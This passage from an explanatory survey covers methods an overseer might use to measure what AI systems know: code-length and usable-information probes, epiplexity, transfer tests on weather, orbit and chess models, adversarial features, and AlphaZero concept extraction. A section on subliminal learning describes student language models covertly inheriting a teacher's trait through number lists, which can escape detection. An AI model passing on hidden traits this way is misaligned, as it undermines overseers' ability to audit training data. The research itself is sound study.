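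Suppose the strings have 100 digits and the errors affect 10 percent of the labels. With the noisy label, the probe needs 0.469 bits to encode each true label, from the first case onward. With the raw string, it needs a full bit per label until it has seen roughly 100 cases, when it can work out the secret selection and predict every later label perfectly. After 100 labels, the total is about 47 bits with the noisy label and 100 with the raw string. After 1,000 labels, the totals are 469 bits and about 100.

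Whitney and colleagues also object that description-length probes always rank representations, even when none is good enough to solve the task. They propose that the researcher set a target for the loss, which is the number of bits needed to encode each label, and count only the bits above that target. With a target of 0.45 bits, the seed network's surplus is 144 bits, all from the first six blocks. If a probe never reaches the target, the researcher knows that the task remains unsolved.

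### Information that a particular observer can use

An intercepted message in a strong cipher contains the enemy's plans, at least according to classical information theory, which allows the reader unlimited computing power. In practice, the reader learns nothing. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, therefore define information relative to V, the set of predictors that an observer is able to use. The uncertainty about Y for an observer who sees X is the lowest average cost that any of these predictors can achieve,

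H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of the average of log₂ 1/f(Y|X),

and the usable information is the reduction in cost that comes from seeing X:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If the best predictor in V were the system that was right 80 percent of the time, the usable information would average 0.278 bits per question. On a single question, the system saves 0.678 bits if it is right and loses 1.322 if it is wrong. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that a negative value means the model would have done better by ignoring the input.

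Computation can create usable information. Decrypting a message adds no information in the classical theory, but it raises the usable information from almost zero to whatever the plain text reveals. A network's layers may do something similar when they turn pixels into features that a simple probe can use to predict the label. Usable information can also depend on direction. For example, multiplying two large primes is much easier than recovering them from their product.

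Xu and colleagues tested the idea on 20-frame videos of moving digits. In one version, the motion was completely predictable, so every pair of frames had the same amount of classical information about each other. Nearby frames were still easier for an image-predicting network to predict from each other, which let Xu and colleagues recover the order of frames fewer than nine steps apart. On a test with 20 simulated genes and 660 data points, usable information was also better than several estimates of classical information for identifying which genes regulate which others.

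In another experiment, they trained networks to hide a sensitive attribute, such as a person's sex, from one type of predictor, but other types could often still extract it. A failed probe therefore shows only that predictors of that type can't use the information, and a more powerful predictor might.

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) uses this framework to measure what a representation adds to a baseline, by comparing a probe trained on the baseline alone with one trained on the baseline and the representation together. With ELMo's word vectors as the baseline, the first layer added 0.22 bits about parts of speech and the second added 0.20. The earlier method trained separate probes on the word vectors and on each layer, then subtracted their results. It gave 0.20 and 0.16, which made the second layer look worse because that layer had lost some information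 the word vectors already contained.

An overseer could use the same method to test whether the network's knowledge is new. If the baseline contains everything gardeners look at, such as seed size, any further saving comes from something in the network's activations that the probe couldn't get from those features. Gardeners might still know it without having written it down.

Hewitt and colleagues consider usable information and description-length probes complementary. Usable information depends on the best predictor in V and doesn't measure how many examples it takes to learn that predictor. Code length does reflect the number of examples needed, but the researcher still has to choose a type of probe.

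### Epiplexity: structure without labels

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that, unlike these probes, doesn't need labels. Epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data.

One of their motivating cases is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess by playing against itself. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes and the training method is also short, yet the trained networks have tens of millions of weights. In principle, a short program could find perfect play by examining every possible game, so theories that ignore computing time imply that AlphaZero learned almost nothing. But no real computer could run that program, so a real player needs the openings, tactics and judgement of positions that AlphaZero acquired.

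The definition is a two-part code with a time limit. Let X be the data and T the limit. Among all programs P that can calculate probabilities for the data and generate samples within T steps, P* is the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over possible data. If several programs tie, P* is the shortest. The two parts of its total are then

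S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)].

S_T is the epiplexity, and H_T is the time-bounded entropy, the part that remains unpredictable. A million coin tosses have a time-bounded entropy of about a million bits but almost no epiplexity, since a tiny program can assign each side a probability of one half. A series that alternates between 0 and 1 has almost none of either. A short program can generate pseudorandom data, but nobody can feasibly predict them, so they count as random for an observer with limited time. English text has both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy, since predicting it well takes a long program and part of it remains unpredictable.

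Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks of different sizes for different lengths of time and choose the network with the smallest total for a given amount of computing. They estimate the length of that network's program in two ways.

The easier estimate is the area between the loss curve and the final loss in prequential coding. In the seed example, that gives an epiplexity of 180 bits and a time-bounded entropy of 400 bits. Finzi and colleagues call this method heuristic. The area is the difference between two code lengths, either of which may be too long, so it isn't guaranteed to be an upper limit on the length of the program. A program of that length also might not run in the available time.

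The other method, requential coding, produces a valid code. It uses a teacher network, which trains on the real data, and a student network, which both the sender and the receiver can run. At each step:

1. The student generates a numbered list of possible training examples. Both sides use the same random seed, so they get the same list.
2. The sender uses the teacher to choose an example, in such a way that the choices follow the teacher's probabilities.
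3. The sender transmits only the number of the chosen example, and both copies of the student train on it.

The cost is roughly the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's probabilities q and the student's probabilities p,

Σ q log₂(q/p).

If the student assigns a probability of 50 percent to each of two answers and the teacher assigns 80 percent to one of them, the message takes 0.278 bits, the same as the saving in the first example. If the student and teacher agree, the message takes almost no bits, even when the data are highly unpredictable. Prequential coding would need bits to encode that unpredictability at every step.

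Qiu and colleagues compared the two codes on networks with 100 million weights that had trained on 2 billion tokens. Requential coding used one to two orders of magnitude fewer bits per token. The full prequential code was longer than the file containing the network's weights, so it gave no useful limit on how much the network had learned. Sending a network by requential coding could be impossibly slow, because the number of examples to try roughly doubles with every bit of divergence, but researchers can measure the code's length just by training both networks and adding up the divergences.

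The resulting code describes the student, which imitates the teacher but isn't identical to it. Finzi and colleagues found that the area estimate was typically several times larger than the requential estimate, but both ranked similar datasets in much the same way. They recommend the area for rough comparisons because requential coding takes 2 to 10 times as long.

### What epiplexity measures in practice

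Some of the clearest results come from cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule determines each cell's next colour from its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells 48 steps ahead. The models soon predicted everything under rule 15, so entropy and epiplexity were both low. They made no progress under rule 30, so entropy was high but epiplexity was almost zero. Rule 54 produces moving shapes that collide in regular ways, and the models kept improving as they trained on it. It had the highest epiplexity of the three, although all the rules are equally short.

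A model may also have to learn more than is in the process that generated its data. In another test, the researchers ran rule 30 for four steps and hid up to five cells of the starting row. Producing such data is easy, but predicting the result requires working out which values for the hidden cells would fit. The models eventually learned to do this. As more cells were hidden, the estimated epiplexity rose and the computing the models needed grew exponentially.

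Finzi and colleagues compared 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small images. Text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess. The images contained the most total information, but more than 99 percent of it was random detail, such as the exact shade of a pixel.

Finzi and colleagues extended the comparison to a trillion tokens using published formulas for how loss falls as models and datasets grow. With unlimited computing power, those formulas imply an epiplexity of about 90 billion bits (11 gigabytes) for text and about 5 billion bits for images of 32 by 32 pixels. These figures are rough because they rely on the area method. Under a standard assumption in cryptography, Finzi and colleagues prove only that some data have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length, far slower than the growth they estimate for natural data.

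Requential coding also shows that the number of weights is a poor measure of how much a network has learned. Qiu and colleagues took networks whose number of weights varied by a factor of about 100 and trained them until they predicted equally well. The larger networks had shorter codes.

### Structure that may be false or useless

Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner extracts, whatever that structure is about. Astrology columns connect star signs with personality traits in consistent ways, and a model that learns these connections will predict the columns better. The connections add to the epiplexity of the text just as facts about chemistry would.

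A large estimate doesn't even show that the data required so much structure, because requential coding gives an upper limit and someone may find a shorter program. Finzi and colleagues saw this happen with rule 54. As they increased the computing budget, models that predicted the final row directly learned more about the moving shapes, and epiplexity rose. Beyond a certain budget, a model that wrote out intermediate rows did better, probably because it had learned the simple rule and could apply it repeatedly. Epiplexity then dropped abruptly, although the predictions had not become worse. Qiu and colleagues also note that the code never gets shorter during training, so it still includes things the student has since forgotten.

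An overseer who only wants to know whether a system has found something real should therefore look at the total saving over a baseline. The 2⁻ᵏ bound applies to that saving, but not to the estimated size of what the system learned.

More structure isn't always more useful either. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games in two formats, with the moves either before or after the final board. The board-first format had higher epiplexity, presumably because the models had to infer how the game could have led to that position. After further training on 50,000 examples of each of two new tasks, the board-first model was clearly better than the other at judging which side was ahead, but only about as good at chess puzzles.

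## Testing whether the knowledge carries over

Finzi and colleagues tested their chess models for transfer by giving them two new tasks. Transfer is the use of what a system has learned under new conditions, on a new task, or by another learner. It is stronger evidence than accuracy on more cases of the old kind, because very different rules can agree on all the old cases. Suppose a seed network has seen only seeds that weigh 10 to 20 milligrams, and the heavier ones sprouted more often. It may have learned that heavier seeds are better, or that seeds close to 20 milligrams are better. Both rules rank every seed in that range the same way, so testing the network on a few 30-milligram seeds could show which one it learned, while testing it on another thousand seeds from the old range could not.

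An overseer could test the seed network under new conditions by showing it photographs of seeds from a drought year. They could test it on a new task by giving it only a few examples and asking it to predict how tall seedlings will grow from the same kind of photographs. They could also test whether the knowledge carries over to a new learner by training a second network on the first one's answers and seeing what the second network can do.

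Failure is harder to interpret than success. Someone who judges tomato seeds well may be useless with orchids and still know a great deal about tomatoes.

### Weather models outside their training data

Pangu-Weather is a neural network that takes the state of the global atmosphere and predicts its state some hours later. It learned from reconstructions of the weather between 1979 and 2017, and nothing in its training forced its predictions to obey the laws of physics. *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (Hakim and Masanam, 2023) checks whether the network learned how air moves or only patterns that keep the forecast error small, by giving it disturbances whose effects meteorologists already know.

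They started from the average atmosphere of a season, which is smoother than the weather on any real day. Left alone, the network would have changed this average state, so they subtracted that change at every step:

x(t+1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f,

where x is the state of the atmosphere, N is the network's forecast, x̄ is the average state and f is a steady influence such as extra heating. Without a disturbance, the state stays at x̄ forever. Any change must therefore come from the disturbance, which they confined to one region. In real air, the effects of a local disturbance take time to travel. Hakim and Masanam expected the network to produce instant effects all over the world, because nothing in its training prevented that.

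This did not happen in any of the four experiments. Weak heating in the tropics set off waves that spread toward higher latitudes over 20 days, in roughly the pattern known from theory. A disturbance over the North Pacific in winter grew into storms with fronts, and the storms were much weaker under summer conditions.

In a test they call particularly hard, Hakim and Masanam created an area of low pressure in the middle of the atmosphere with no matching wind. Real air would start to flow toward the low, and the Earth's rotation would deflect it until it circled the low. In the network's forecast, the wind blew toward the low at about 5 metres per second after one hour. By the third hour it had doubled in speed and begun to turn clockwise, and by the sixth it was blowing almost along the lines of equal pressure. On the equator, where the deflection is weak, the wind turned more slowly.

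The fourth experiment placed low-pressure areas of different strengths in the subtropical Atlantic. Those less than about 5 hectopascals deep did not intensify, while deeper ones quickly became hurricanes. When the researchers repeated a run that had produced a hurricane, but removed the water vapour from its starting conditions, the storm decayed. This agrees with the physics, since hurricanes draw their energy from condensing vapour.

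Hakim and Masanam chose the tests subjectively, and they compared the results with published research instead of running a physics-based model on the same disturbances, so the agreement is mostly qualitative. The output also jumped slightly whenever they switched between the versions of the network that forecast 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead. But a network that had only memorised weather maps would be unlikely to get the timing of the wind's turn about right.

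Like unfamiliar starting points, events of unprecedented strength test a model outside its training data. In 2025, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested AI weather models on gray-swan tropical cyclones. A gray swan is an extreme event that is plausible but has never been observed. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) counts the 2025 study among those that found substantial shortcomings with severe cyclones and record-breaking weather. These results raised the concern that the models succeed only in conditions well represented in their training data. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) cites a study by Zhang and colleagues in which physics-based models forecast record-breaking extremes better than AI models did.

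A typhoon that moves in a rare way can be as hard to predict as one of rare strength. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reassessed Pangu-Weather on storms from 2020 to 2024. The model predicted typhoon tracks better than physics-based models overall, but did badly on rare sudden turns, such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023. Earlier evidence that it could handle extreme typhoons came from two storms that were extreme mainly in strength, not in their paths.

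Newer models do better with cyclones in general. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* tested three of them on 178 tropical cyclones. The operational versions outperformed a leading physics-based system, and their percentage improvement was larger near cyclones than worldwide. This is good evidence of skill with cyclones, but most of the 178 may have been within the range of the training data.

Gray swans are by definition missing from the record, so researchers have to simulate them. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used a weather model to search for small changes to the starting conditions of real hurricanes that would make the outcome extreme. They turned Hurricane Fiona of 2022 into a storm with a track like Hurricane Sandy's and a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower. An overseer could test an AI model on such storms, but would need a separate physics-based model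 to supply the right answers.

Pangu-Weather can know something real about wind, pressure and moisture and still forecast a record-breaking storm poorly. Anyone who claims that its knowledge transfers should therefore say under what conditions it has been tested.

### Adapting a network to a new task

Kepler could predict where a planet would be because he knew the shape of its orbit. Newton's laws gave the same predictions and also answered other questions, such as how strongly the sun pulls on the planet. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a network trained to predict orbits had learned anything like Newton's laws. Their method, the inductive bias probe, measures the network's tendency to prefer some rules over others when the data fit several. Unlike the probes in earlier sections, it doesn't read the network's activations.

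Their simplest example is a marker that moves along a row of five squares, starting on the first. The network sees only the moves. "Right, right, left" and "stay, right, stay" both leave the marker on the second square. The square is the state, and a learner that keeps track of it should treat these two sequences alike in any new task that depends only on where the marker is. The probe tests this in five steps:

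1. The researchers specify a world model, a rule that assigns a state to every input.
2. They give each state a random label, 0 or 1, and label 100 sequences accordingly.
3. They fine-tune a copy of the network on these sequences, meaning that they train it a little further, and collect its predictions for other sequences.
4. They repeat this with new random labels until they have 100 adapted copies.
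5. They compare the predictions for pairs of sequences across all the copies.

Let same(i, j) be 1 if a copy gives sequences i and j the same label, and 0 if it doesn't. The two scores are

R-IB = average of same(i, j) over pairs in the same state,

D-IB = 1 − average of same(i, j) over pairs in different states.

R-IB measures whether the network gives the same answer for inputs that share a state, and D-IB measures whether it gives different answers for inputs in different states. Both are necessary because a network that always gave the same answer would have a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero. Vafa and colleagues rescale them so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

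A transformer trained on the five squares always predicted a legal next move, but it scored only 0.48 for respecting states and 0.68 for distinguishing them. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. In the board game Othello, where the state is the position on the board, a transformer's predicted moves were legal 99.9 percent of the time, yet it scored 0.70 and 0.62. The network was more likely to treat two different boards alike if they allowed the same moves, so it seems to have tracked legal moves more than the board itself.

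For the orbits, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. On new ones, its mean squared error for the next position was about 6,000 times smaller than that of simply assuming that each planet stays put. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. After seeing 1 percent of the true forces in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest badly.

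In a larger test, they fine-tuned it on forces from thousands of solar systems, then applied symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predictions. Five samples gave five different formulas, all nonsensical. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), so distance had no effect. As a control, the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple predictor that copied the forces from the most similar known cases. The same search then found Newton's law in all five samples, so the task was possible with the data provided.

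### What a failed adaptation leaves open

The probe's results call for caution. On the Othello tasks, an untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, at least as well as the trained one. But when Vafa and colleagues then trained both to tell which player had more pieces on the board, the trained network was right 95.6 percent of the time and the untrained one 75.4 percent. Its earlier training had evidently taught it something useful about the board that the two scores missed. Still, across the networks they tested, better scores correlated with better results on such questions, at between 0.46 and 0.97.

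The scores also depend on how much fine-tuning the researchers allow. When they raised the number of fine-tuning examples for Othello from 10 to 500, the transformer's score for distinguishing states rose from 0.36 to 0.85, while its score for respecting them fell from 0.86 to 0.58. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing networks under the same settings than as absolute measures of knowledge.

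A system may also have the knowledge and not apply it. Vafa and colleagues gave three 2025 language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet and ten values of the force, without telling them that the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions were poor, although Newton's law was certainly in the training texts of all three.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the orbit network's failure to the way it received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started every bin with its own random list of numbers, so at first the network had no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that it had only partly learned this in training. The best linear reading of its internal coordinates explained 86 percent of the variation in the true ones, and a circular orbit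 broke up into four fuzzy clouds. The network therefore lacked the reliable distances it needed to calculate a force that depends on distance.

Liu and colleagues therefore used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training orbits so that the network learned to handle its own small errors. With these changes, a transformer learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of force. Applying Newton's laws requires only the recent past, because two successive positions give both where the planet is and how fast it is moving, while fitting an ellipse requires a longer stretch of the orbit.

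The researchers chose that restriction because they knew what Newton's laws require, and they used idealised orbits around a single fixed sun. They also looked for forces inside the network, while Vafa and colleagues looked at what their network did after adaptation. The two results are compatible. A network that fits ellipses has real knowledge of orbits, which a test for Newton's law could easily miss.

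Vafa and colleagues' probe needs a world model specified in advance, as they acknowledge, and nobody could write one down for something that only the machine knows. An overseer can still check whether learning one task makes another easier. *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules* (Mathew, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a game built for such experiments. The player sorts nine objects into four buckets by a secret rule and finds out only whether each move is accepted. Because people write the rules, they know which ones share structure and can test whether a network that has learned one learns another more easily. An overseer would compare an opaque system with an untrained copy, as in the Othello question about who has more pieces.

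### Learning from images with the wrong labels

Another test is to pass the knowledge to a new learner. Schut and colleagues did this with a student network when choosing which of AlphaZero's concepts to teach to people. Another experiment of this kind began with adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network misclassify them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the alterations often change patterns that really predict what is in a photograph, whereas many researchers had regarded the network's mistakes as bugs.

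In "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then picked a wrong class for every training image, altered the image until the network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. A photograph might still look like a dog to any person but carry the label "cat". They trained a new network on only these images and tested it on normal photographs with the correct labels. They repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which has nine classes of animals.

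| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---:|---:|
| Normal photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with a random new label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with every class moved to the next | 43.7% | 64.4% |
| Guessing evenly among the classes | 10% | 11% |

When the classes were moved, the new network classified 43.7 percent of normal photographs correctly, which is lower than its result with random labels but more striking. Random labels made the visible content of an image useless for predicting its label. When all the dogs carried the label of the next class, the visible content reliably predicted the wrong label, so a network that relied on it would have misclassified nearly every normal photograph.

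The even-guessing baseline is a little too easy to beat on Restricted ImageNet. Dogs make up 118 of the 203 original categories behind its nine classes, so always answering "dog" could score about 58 percent on photographs spread evenly over those categories. But neither set of altered labels rewarded the new network for favouring dogs.

Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features. For two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is a function f that assigns a number to each image x. It is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, and robustly useful if the average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the most damaging small change to each image. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful, so it helps classify ordinary photographs, but an attacker can reverse it without visibly changing the image.

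### Whether such features are real

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, searched for image changes that would fool one network but leave ten others unaffected, and found changes that did not help a new network classify normal photographs. His altered images fooled their target 98.6 percent of the time and a freshly trained network only 0.8 percent of the time, whereas images made by the usual method fooled a new network 52.1 percent of the time. He then trained a network on his images, with each one labeled as the next class. It got only 2.5 percent of normal photographs right and gave the next class's label 75.9 percent of the time, so it had learned what people see in the images.

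Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also saw the result as support for their view, because the images that failed to fool other networks were the same ones that networks learned nothing useful from. More recent work, such as *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), accepts that some adversarial examples come from useful features and others do not.

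Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, objected that the alterations weren't needed. He trained a network to about 63 percent accuracy, then kept only the 18,768 training images it got wrong, unaltered and labeled with its wrong answers. A new network trained on these images correctly classified 49.7 percent of normal photographs. He then had a network that reads handwritten digits label pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labeled an 8. A new network trained only on the clothing pictures with these labels read 91 percent of real digits correctly.

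Wallace concluded that the labels leak what the first network has learned. Ilyas and colleagues answered that this leak is itself a transfer of useful features, and that Nakkiran's images also carried labels consistent with the first network but passed nothing on. The two sides hardly disagree that the first network had learned something real. Pictures of clothing don't show how to read digits, so the second network's ability must have come from the first, which had learned from real digits.

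A further objection is that a real feature should help under different methods of learning, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They trained networks on images that contained only robust features or only non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, ordinary training with labels kept 88 percent of the normal accuracy with the robust images and 64.5 percent with the non-robust ones. When the networks instead learned to remove noise from images, and a simple classifier then used their representations, the robust images kept 86.1 percent and the non-robust ones 14.1 percent. Li and colleagues therefore call non-robust features shortcuts specific to one method of learning.

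Their requirement is stricter than the working definition of knowledge. Non-robust features meet that definition because they helped the new network with normal photographs it had never seen. Li and colleagues also obtained the non-robust images from a network trained with labels, which may have favoured learners of the same type. But the result still gives an overseer reason to treat success with one new learner as limited evidence about another, including a person.

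People may also be able to detect such patterns to some extent. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical discussion, describes experiments in which people saw adversarial images and guessed how a machine had labeled them. They did well above chance for most of the images.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pick up a trait from data that seem unrelated to that trait. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure clearly. The researcher tells a teacher model that it loves cats and asks it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. The researcher then discards any answer that contains anything but numbers and fine-tunes a student model on the rest. The student never sees the instruction about cats, but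 when asked for its favourite animal, it may say "cat" far more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the teacher and student starting with the same weights. Giving a model a preference for cats changes its internal calculations a little, which slightly shifts its other outputs, including the numbers it generates. If the student starts with the same weights, adjusting them to imitate those numbers tends to move them toward the teacher's weights, which also gives the student the preference for cats. A model with different starting weights could imitate the same numbers by changing in some other way.

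Later experiments mostly support this. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between two unrelated models, OLMo and Qwen. Qwen chose cats 2.0 percent of the time before training on OLMo's numbers and 1.2 percent after. When OLMo was trained on Qwen's numbers, its rate went from 1.5 to 1.7 percent.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) searched for weaker effects by training thousands of small students under many settings. They counted how many ended up with a stronger preference than any of the control students, whose teachers had no added preference.

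| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those, in percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Luck is unlikely to explain even the last row. That row covers 774 students, and chance alone would produce more than 229 only about one time in twenty. The effect therefore doesn't require a shared base model, but it is usually small without one.

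Part of the signal can be as simple as how often each number comes first in the teacher's answers. Tang and colleagues counted these frequencies and used them to generate random lists of numbers. The lists passed on between 40 and 92 percent of the preference in the Pythia models, and between 5 and 36 percent in OLMo. Schrodi and colleagues had found much of the signal elsewhere, in the rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different numbers. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), ignoring those positions in training removes most of the transfer.

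The effect is also easy to miss, and an overseer who tested a student in only one setting could conclude that nothing had been passed on. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher that loved wolves. In the best case, the student chose wolves 50.4 percent of the time when the test began with the same standard instruction as its training, and 12.9 percent when that instruction was missing. Before training, it chose them 8.9 percent of the time. The effect also depended on the size of the small add-on that they trained in place of the full network, and it vanished when they trained every weight. Tang and colleagues, however, did find the effect in a small Pythia model after training all its weights.

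*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students acquire the teacher's preference along with related ones, and that the related ones often grow more. A student's trait therefore doesn't show exactly which trait the teacher had.

All of this is transfer, which proves that the numbers contain information about the teacher, but that information need not be true of anything else. A love of cats is neither true nor false, and a teacher that wrongly associated blue trays with good seeds might pass that on just as well. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* notes that students can even learn to predict the outputs of a network with random weights. This ability is real and testable, but it is knowledge only of an arbitrary network.

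Ilyas and colleagues scored the new network on normal photographs with correct labels, so the relabelled images provided evidence about the world. In subliminal learning, researchers instead score the student by how much it resembles the teacher. An overseer who trains a second network on the seed network's answers should therefore check the second network's predictions against which seeds sprout, since the two networks may agree because they share a mistake.

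## Teaching a system's unnamed concepts to people: the AlphaZero experiment

The new learner can also be a person. If people study a system's examples and then do better on cases they haven't seen, they have learned something from the system, even if nobody can say what it is. Schut and colleagues tried this with AlphaZero and four chess grandmasters.

### Concepts that already had names

For any position, AlphaZero's network gives each move a probability and estimates how the game will end, and its search uses both to explore possible continuations. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) studied only the network. They trained linear probes on its activations to predict things chess players already have names for, such as whether the player to move is in check, or how Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, rates the threats on the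 board.

For many concepts, the probes did badly on the raw input and on an untrained network, then improved rapidly after about 32,000 of the 1 million training steps. Probes trained on random labels scored zero. AlphaZero had therefore learned something close to many human concepts without seeing a human game.

The probe for Stockfish's total score rated White's position too highly in 12 of its most extreme errors, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. The network may already have been accounting for the capture.

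But such probes need labels, so they could not find anything in M−H, the knowledge that only the machine has.

### Finding a concept by contrast

The method of Schut and colleagues needs no labels. When AlphaZero chooses a move, its search has compared the line it expects to follow with others that it rejects. If there is a reason for the choice, some pattern in the network's activations should be stronger along the chosen line than along the rejected ones. The method looks for the simplest direction with this property:

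minimise Σ|vᵢ|

subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ,ⱼ for every step t and every rejected line j.

Here v is the concept vector, z⁺ₜ is the list of activations t steps into the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ,ⱼ is the list at the same step of rejected line j. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, as a linear probe does. Minimising the sum pushes most entries of v to zero, which fits the idea that a concept is a unit of knowledge without irrelevant parts. If AlphaZero chose a line to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequalities reverse.

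Suppose a layer has three units. The chosen line's activations exceed the rejected line's by (0.6, −0.3, 0) at the first step and by (0.5, 0.4, −0.4) at the second. The vector (2, 0, 0) gives the chosen line an advantage of 1.2 at the first step and 1.0 at the second. No vector with a smaller sum of absolute values gives it an advantage of at least 1 at both steps, so the method would attribute the choice to the first unit alone.

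The published formula does not include the "at least 1". Without it, the inequalities also hold when every entry of v is zero, which gives the smallest possible sum, so the actual calculation must have excluded that answer somehow.

Even with a minimum advantage, finding a vector is easy. The layer the team used most has 16,384 units, so a vector there has 16,384 numbers to adjust. The lines were 5 or 10 positions deep, so one starting position produced at most about 60 inequalities. Some vector will nearly always satisfy so few, even if AlphaZero had no reason for its choice. The team left out rejected lines that the search had rated about as highly as the chosen one, but the existence of a vector is still almost no evidence of a concept.

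The team checked that the method could recover concepts people already know. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study with a long appendix, reports that on positions kept out of the calculation, the inequalities held 99 percent of the time for the presence of a piece such as a knight, 92 percent for strategic themes from a collection of puzzles, and 76 percent for concepts from Stockfish. When the team nudged AlphaZero's activations in the direction of a theme's vector, the network solved more puzzles on that theme. This is better evidence than a probe's accuracy because it shows that the direction influences the network's choice of moves.

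### Which concepts to keep

The team wanted concepts that AlphaZero had learned late, when it was already very strong. They simulated 1,308 games and kept the 3,974 positions where the final version and an earlier one disagreed about the best move. The earlier version was 75 Elo points weaker, so by the standard formula the final version should score about 0.61 points per game against it. The 2023 version of the study gives 0.68, which would require a gap of about 131 Elo points. A position on which two such strong players disagree is probably difficult, but people may still know the idea behind the right move.

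The team next filtered the vectors for teachability. For each one, they searched 30,000 positions from AlphaZero's games for prototypes, which are other positions where the same vector satisfies the inequalities. Almost any vector will have some. If each inequality had a 50% chance of holding, five would all hold in 1 position out of 32, or about 940 of the 30,000. A concept therefore counts as teachable only if studying some of its prototypes helps with the others.

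The student was an older copy of AlphaZero's network. For each concept, Schut and colleagues took the latest copy that agreed with the final version on the best move in less than 20 percent of the test positions. They trained it to match the final version's move probabilities on some prototypes, then counted how often it found the final version's move in prototypes it hadn't seen. They report that choosing the student this way eliminated 97.6 percent of the concepts.

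A student with a much stronger teacher should improve no matter what it studies, so other students served as a control. They learned from random positions in AlphaZero's games, also with AlphaZero's moves as the answers, and improved much less than the students that learned from prototypes. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes improved a student as much as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training.

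However, the students that learned from prototypes also did better than the others on random positions. The prototypes were evidently better teaching material in general, so only part of these students' advantage can be specific to the concept.

The last filter was novelty. The team ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network. They extracted a set of basic directions from each group of activations and tried to rebuild every concept vector from the first k directions in each set. The novelty score is

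(error with the human directions) − (error with AlphaZero's directions).

If the human directions miss 30 percent of a vector and AlphaZero's miss 22 percent, the score is 0.08. A concept passed only if its score was above zero for every k that the team tried. This filter removed 27.1 percent of the concepts that had passed the teachability filter. Out of 1,000 vectors, 24 would pass the teachability filter, and 17 or 18 of those would also pass this one.

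The score compares AlphaZero's games with the games people have played, not with what people know. A grandmaster may understand an idea that rarely comes up in play. The comparison also favors AlphaZero's vectors, because they came from its own games.

### Did AlphaZero's games contain more?

Schut and colleagues also used these activations as evidence that M−H is not empty. They compared ranks, where the rank of a set of activations is the number of independent directions needed to describe it.

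| Where the team measured the rank | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Maximum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
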